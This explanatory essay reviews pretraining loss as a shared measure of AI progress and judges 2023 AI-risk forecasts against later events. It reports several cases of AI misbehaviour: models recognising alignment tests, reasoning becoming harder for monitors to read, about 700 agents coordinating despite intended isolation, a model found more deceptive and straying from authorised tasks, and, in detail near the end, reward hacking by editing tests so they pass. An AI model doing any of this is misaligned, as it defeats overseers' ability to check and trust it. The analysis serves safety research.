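This fits the timing of the earlier acceleration in the indices, which Epoch AI dates to the arrival of reasoning models. Within a few months, developers began using more RL, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more computation on each answer. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. METR offers the explanation only as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If Ord is right about the code, that would explain part of the puzzle, because a drop in loss mainly on code would give less reason to expect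 faster progress on everything else.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki published the figures mainly because he wanted companies to use loss as a shared measure of how advanced their models are. He wrote that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that common safety measures were more urgent. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki argued that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". Extrapolating from recent progress, he expected further transformative abilities once the loss reached 0.68 to 0.70, but said he did not know what they would be.

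In that range the perplexity is about 2, so a model would on average be as uncertain about the next token of OpenAI's code as someone guessing a coin toss. OpenAI's internal model is already close, with a loss of 0.732. At the rate METR measured, OpenAI would reach the range in another two and a half to four months.

Pachocki also expected the usual methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well at that point, partly because models would more often know that someone was testing them. His proposal works as follows:

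1. Developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements.
2. They also agree on a concrete advance in understanding or monitoring models, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.
3. Nobody crosses the limit until researchers have made that advance.
4. The developers then set the next limit in the same way.

A limit on loss would catch efficient models that fall under the legal thresholds, because loss reflects better methods and data as well as compute. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also argued that loss sums up many abilities in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests, and can be a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before RL, which may carry its own risks.

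He named four difficulties himself, and Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, list them in their reply. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are not tied to any specific danger, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The first difficulty seems solvable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared set of test text, and Ivanov's study shows that researchers can adjust for different tokenizers. Davidmanheim noted that a limit on per-token loss without this adjustment would be unfair to Anthropic, because its finer tokens would make its models look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not difficult.

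### Gaming the number

A company that has to keep its model's loss above a certain level can raise that loss without making the model less useful. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer could build a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite.

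An auditor would notice that trick at once, but 机器之心 reports subtler ones from Kaplan's article. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, train the model to do something other than predict the next token, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each of these might raise the measured loss without harming the model after RL. A company might also do some of them for ordinary reasons, so it would be unclear what counted as cheating.

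Kaplan's strongest point is that a company could report a high prediction loss with almost no harm to its business, because customers do not pay for a low one. To get a low score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch that lie more easily than an inflated loss.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other possible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known text. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether better predictions return. These checks would probably stop crude tricks, but companies would have to open their most secret work to outsiders, which is a much bigger demand than publishing a number.

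### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of RL, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 had already shown. Ivanov estimated how much this matters by fitting a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss. At the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. So about 52% of the progress (range 35% to 75%) would have continued if loss had stopped falling.

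By this estimate, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably find ways to build more capable models without crossing the limit.

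Kaplan also argued that the shift to RL would be dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would apply much more RL to smaller base models, and might even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A scoring mistake in one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task, and Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

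As evidence that a better base model helps, he gave the results of an automated test for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through the same post-training. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan called this preliminary, and it is weak evidence for his conclusion. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the test. The comparison holds post-training fixed, so it does not show what happens when a developer applies much more RL to a small model.

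A better base model may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan acknowledged both findings and added that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. He replied that the monitors are also models and improve along with the ones they monitor. Better monitors help only if there is still written reasoning to read. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether a very strong predictor whose reasoning is hidden is riskier than a weaker one that has been through much more RL, and neither company has published evidence that settles it.

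### Unused methods and other ways to slow down

A limit on finished models would not stop companies from looking for better methods. Suppose developers agree to stay at a loss of 0.70 for a year, but their researchers keep finding improvements at the present rate, lowering the achievable loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit ends or somebody breaks it, the next model could go almost straight to 0.54. Larsen and colleagues call this an algorithmic overhang, and point out that a rival could also steal the unused methods. Aaronson raised the same problem about chips in 2023. Larsen and colleagues' forecast is slightly less severe for Pachocki's plan than for a limit on all abilities, because companies could go on using what they learned about post-training.

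They still supported the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good, and companies could avoid the rush by raising the limit slowly. They treated the neglect of RL as a reason to add other rules, not to reject this one, and preferred a version that would also restrict research on pretraining. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, was more critical. He considered it a mistake to limit the models instead of the research, and would rather cap the compute that companies use for research or make them wait before using a new model. He also doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to continue.

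Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with other measures: an index of abilities after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are. Outside evaluators would test internal models with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to. Companies might also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The plan would address most of what loss misses, but 机器之心's account of it gives no numerical threshold at which a company would have to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and would work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft.

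## How the fears and forecasts of 2023 stand at the end of 2026

By December 2026, neither the catastrophe nor the stall people forecast in 2023 had happened. Developers had released many models more powerful than GPT-4, and progress had sped up, though larger pretraining runs were not the main reason. Models now have some of the abilities people feared. They have found weaknesses in cryptography and are speeding up AI research. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Some of the most worried researchers now fear what a model learns by seeking rewards more than what it learns by predicting text.

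### The models after GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was about any system more powerful than GPT-4, while Yudkowsky's forecast the next day was about superhuman AI, whenever it came. Aaronson could imagine GPT-5 either ending the world or saving it, and did not claim to know the odds. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no catastrophe followed.

In 2023, people feared another step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which multiplied training compute by about 67. Repeating that step would bring training compute to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 used only about a seventh of that. One outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos, from 2026, at about 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is right, the feared jump in scale took three years to arrive.

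Mythos was therefore a fair test of Aaronson's "sharp turn" from a harmless model to a catastrophic one. Before the release, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the improvement was roughly on trend, and that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on information from Anthropic.

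The lack of a catastrophe is strong evidence against the view that one was nearly certain, but only weak evidence against the view that one was possible. Someone in 2023 might have been evenly split between thinking that each new generation of models had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and thinking that it had a 0.1% chance. After three generations without a catastrophe, that person should give the first view a probability of 11%. If the first view had put the chance at 10% per generation, its probability would fall only to 42%. Most signatories of the 2023 statements gave no number. Yudkowsky's forecast remains untested, because nobody has built an AI that surpasses people in general.

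### The stall

In *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models*, Fodor expected progress to slow sharply once companies could no longer afford much larger models. He was partly right about scale. Training runs grew more slowly than the fourfold a year many people expected, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But progress did not slow. Fodor reasoned that past gains had come from both larger models and better methods, so better methods alone would bring less. This assumed that methods would stay about as productive as they had been. Developers then found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers worked very well, and the leading score on Epoch AI's index went on to rise more than twice as fast as before.

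LeCun's argument about compounding errors has also proved a poor forecast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. By LeCun's formula, a model with an error rate of ε per step succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/ε steps, so tasks ten times longer require an error rate ten times lower. A model can lower its error rate by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and RL can reward both. In mid-2026, METR (2026) reported that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify.

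A slowdown could still come. *METR Time Horizons* predicts one in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can multiply a small RL budget many times over, but not one that already takes up much of its compute.

Fodor also thought language models would take decades to have major economic effects, as cars and computers had. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, a fifteenfold increase over the two years. Growth in 2026 was faster still. Adoption has been faster than Fodor expected, but this does not refute his forecast, because revenue can grow long before most workplaces change how they operate. His main prediction, that language models would almost certainly not match people across a wide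 range of tasks within five or ten years, can't be judged until 2028 and 2033.

OpenAI's forecast that superintelligence could arrive within the decade is not due yet either. The company also planned to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, but it disbanded the team working on this in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

### Six months

Nobody paused in 2023, so the value of a six-month pause has to be estimated from what happened without one. Anthropic published its first safety policy within six months of the letter, and Biden signed his executive order about seven months after it. But California did not pass a law on the safety of frontier models until two and a half years after the letter. Six months would probably have been enough time for companies to write their first policies, which they did anyway, but far too little to set up the regulators and auditors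 that the institute wanted.

A six-month pause would hold back more progress now than in 2023. On Epoch AI's index, models gained about 3 points every six months before reasoning models appeared and about 7 points afterwards. The critics who called six months arbitrary were right, because the value of a pause depends on how far models would otherwise advance during it and how people use the time.

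The idea of slowing down also gained an important supporter in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The institute had asked for outside auditors in 2023, when none of the leading developers would agree to its pause.

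### Abilities that nobody announced

The Hugging Face attack is a test of the claim that dangerous abilities arrive without warning. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. The way the agents used this ability was harder to foresee. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents found a way to communicate and work together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

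Branwen's forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he listed his predictions for the next two years, and he later graded many of them himself. He correctly expected the largest conventional models to stop growing in parameters after DeepMind's new scaling laws, and he named mathematics as a possible surprise because models were getting better at code and at writing out their reasoning. By his own account, his most important mistake was thinking the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success a few months later made them change course.

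Despite these successes, tests may not always give a warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that abilities that matter to AI research have become harder to test. Once a model can solve almost every task in a test, the test can't reveal a further large gain, even if the ability is growing smoothly.

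### Biology

In 2023, Seth Finkelstein pointed out that terrorists could use search engines as well as chatbots. To test how much a model adds, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

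This is the best evidence so far that laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge of what to do. But the trial did not test the stronger models of 2026 or trained biologists, who might gain more because they already have that skill. Very few people in either group finished all the core tasks, so the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

Developers have become more cautious anyway. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. These decisions show what Anthropic thinks it has to guard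 against, and they don't contradict the trial, which measured what novices achieved.

Much of the knowledge must come from pretraining, since that is when models are trained on the scientific literature. RL may have made models better at diagnosing a failed experiment, but no developer has published a comparison showing how much each stage contributes.

### Persuasion

Hinton feared that models would become very good at manipulating people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers.

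On this measure, AI is already better than people who persuade for a living. Hinton had a broader fear, that a system would use persuasion to gain control for itself. Such a system would have to choose its own target, hide its purpose and get people to make much larger sacrifices than a donation. The experiments did not test any of this.

Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain the result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that post-training could raise a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The 2026 systems may also have gained their advantage through post-training and prompting.

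### Hacking and cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

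This is the closest case to what people feared in 2023, because a model found something new that an attacker could use. The discovery came before any release, so the companies had time to warn the government. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so others with models of similar strength may be able to do the same, and they may be less careful.

Neither company has said whether the ability came from pretraining, RL or the software around the models. RL is a plausible cause of AI's progress in hacking generally, because a program can check whether an attack works. METR lists finding security flaws among the tasks where progress is easy to verify and agents do best.

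### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a good test of superhuman ability, because no person has solved them and the answers can't be in the training text. In early November 2026, an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain problems. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system ran an Anthropic model that is not available to the public and found the proof on the third day of a run.

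A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). A computer has checked the main result in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

Cotton-Barratt expected progress to slow near the level of the best human work, and models have since passed that level in at least some areas of mathematics. But he allowed that further training and software might take models beyond it, and Millidge made a similar exception for fields where someone can recognise a good answer. Mathematics suits RL unusually well because a program can check a formal proof and will reject a wrong one, however persuasive it is. These results are therefore poor evidence that pretraining alone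 can produce superhuman ability, or that models will soon be as strong in fields where nobody can check the answer.

The exact contributions are unknown because both models are internal. The startup's research software clearly contributed to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, but its share is as hard to measure as training's.

### AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The table compares Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

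| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |

The lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. All the estimates rely on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for with RL.

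*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

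Many specialists had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling implies for researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute contributes c to the yearly rate of progress and methods contribute s, and the total doubles while c stays the same, the contribution of methods has to rise to:

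2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

Methods must now improve 2 + c/s times as fast as before, where c and s are the earlier contributions of compute and methods to progress. If the two contributed equally, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that their labour and this compute matter equally, so the rate of progress grows with the square root of each. To make progress 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises her estimate for today to about 10, since faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

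The agreement between these two figures depends on an assumption about how much labour contributes to progress. If progress grew with the 0.7th power of labour, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would require labour to be only 3.7 times as productive, instead of 6.3. Self-reports are also unreliable. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Kwa (2026), also at METR, looked instead at the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as it had been between 2021 and 2024. From this he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. The evidence that Anthropic's overall progress has sped up is therefore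 better than the evidence for any particular gain per researcher.

Better models could speed up research further, which would produce still better models. Suppose that each step of progress doubles the pace of research, and that the first step takes a year. The second would take six months, the third three months, and all the steps after the first would fit into one more year. Cotra reports that a naive extrapolation of the present acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow the process, and so could poor judgement about which results matter, which METR had noticed in Mythos 5.

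Anthropic has a safety threshold that applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

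Outsiders can't check the estimate and have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers. Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough to do this work, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it shares a workplace with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic and its findings were awkward for the company, which counts against a simple bias in Anthropic's favour. METR saw data on both pretraining and RL, but the public figures don't show which AI has improved more.

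### Loss of control

Anthropic's August report also raised its rating of the risk that the company's models might pursue goals of their own and cause a catastrophe, from very low in February to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the report's private version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

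The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but gives little reassurance about later ones, because the protection that comes from limited ability disappears as models improve.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

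This is one of the few public cases in which a developer stopped the release of a leading model because of a test of alignment rather than of dangerous ability. In 2023, critics of the pause letter asked how anyone would recognise a model that was too dangerous, and in this case the developer did so with its own tests. OpenAI has not explained whether pretraining, RL or something else caused the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model is likely to have it too.

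Such tests only work if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model may therefore behave well in an alignment test only because it has recognised the test.

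### From prediction to reward

In 2016, Paul Christiano suggested that a very good predictor might be misled by strange explanations for its data. His main worry is now reinforcement learning. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) explains his reasoning that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

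In pretraining, a model can't improve its loss by cheating, because nothing it does changes the text it has to predict. In RL, its actions affect the score. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program and earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. It can repair the program or change the tests so that they always pass, and a grader that doesn't check whether the tests were changed gives both the same reward.

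The usual training method can make cheating worse on the hardest problems. If eight attempts include seven honest failures and one successful cheat, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The GRPO formula then gives the cheat an advantage of 2.65 and each honest failure an advantage of −0.38, so training pushes the model strongly towards cheating and slightly away from honest work. The developer can prevent this by fixing the grader, but only after noticing the flaw, and Anthropic alone runs thousands of training environments.

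A model that learns to cheat on tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and undermine safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for either. Other researchers have seen similar effects after training models on examples of cheating.

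One explanation is that a base model learns, by predicting human text, that people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others, so rewarding it for cheating may also strengthen the other traits of a person who cheats. This would fit janus's idea that a language model simulates characters. It would also explain why the misbehaviour spread much less when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, since a character who takes a permitted shortcut is not being dishonest.

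The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat. It shows that the problem can arise from ordinary programming tasks with flawed graders, but not how common it is in released models. Christiano's three-year forecast goes well beyond this evidence. It depends on how capable models become, how often they learn to cheat, and whether developers notice in time.
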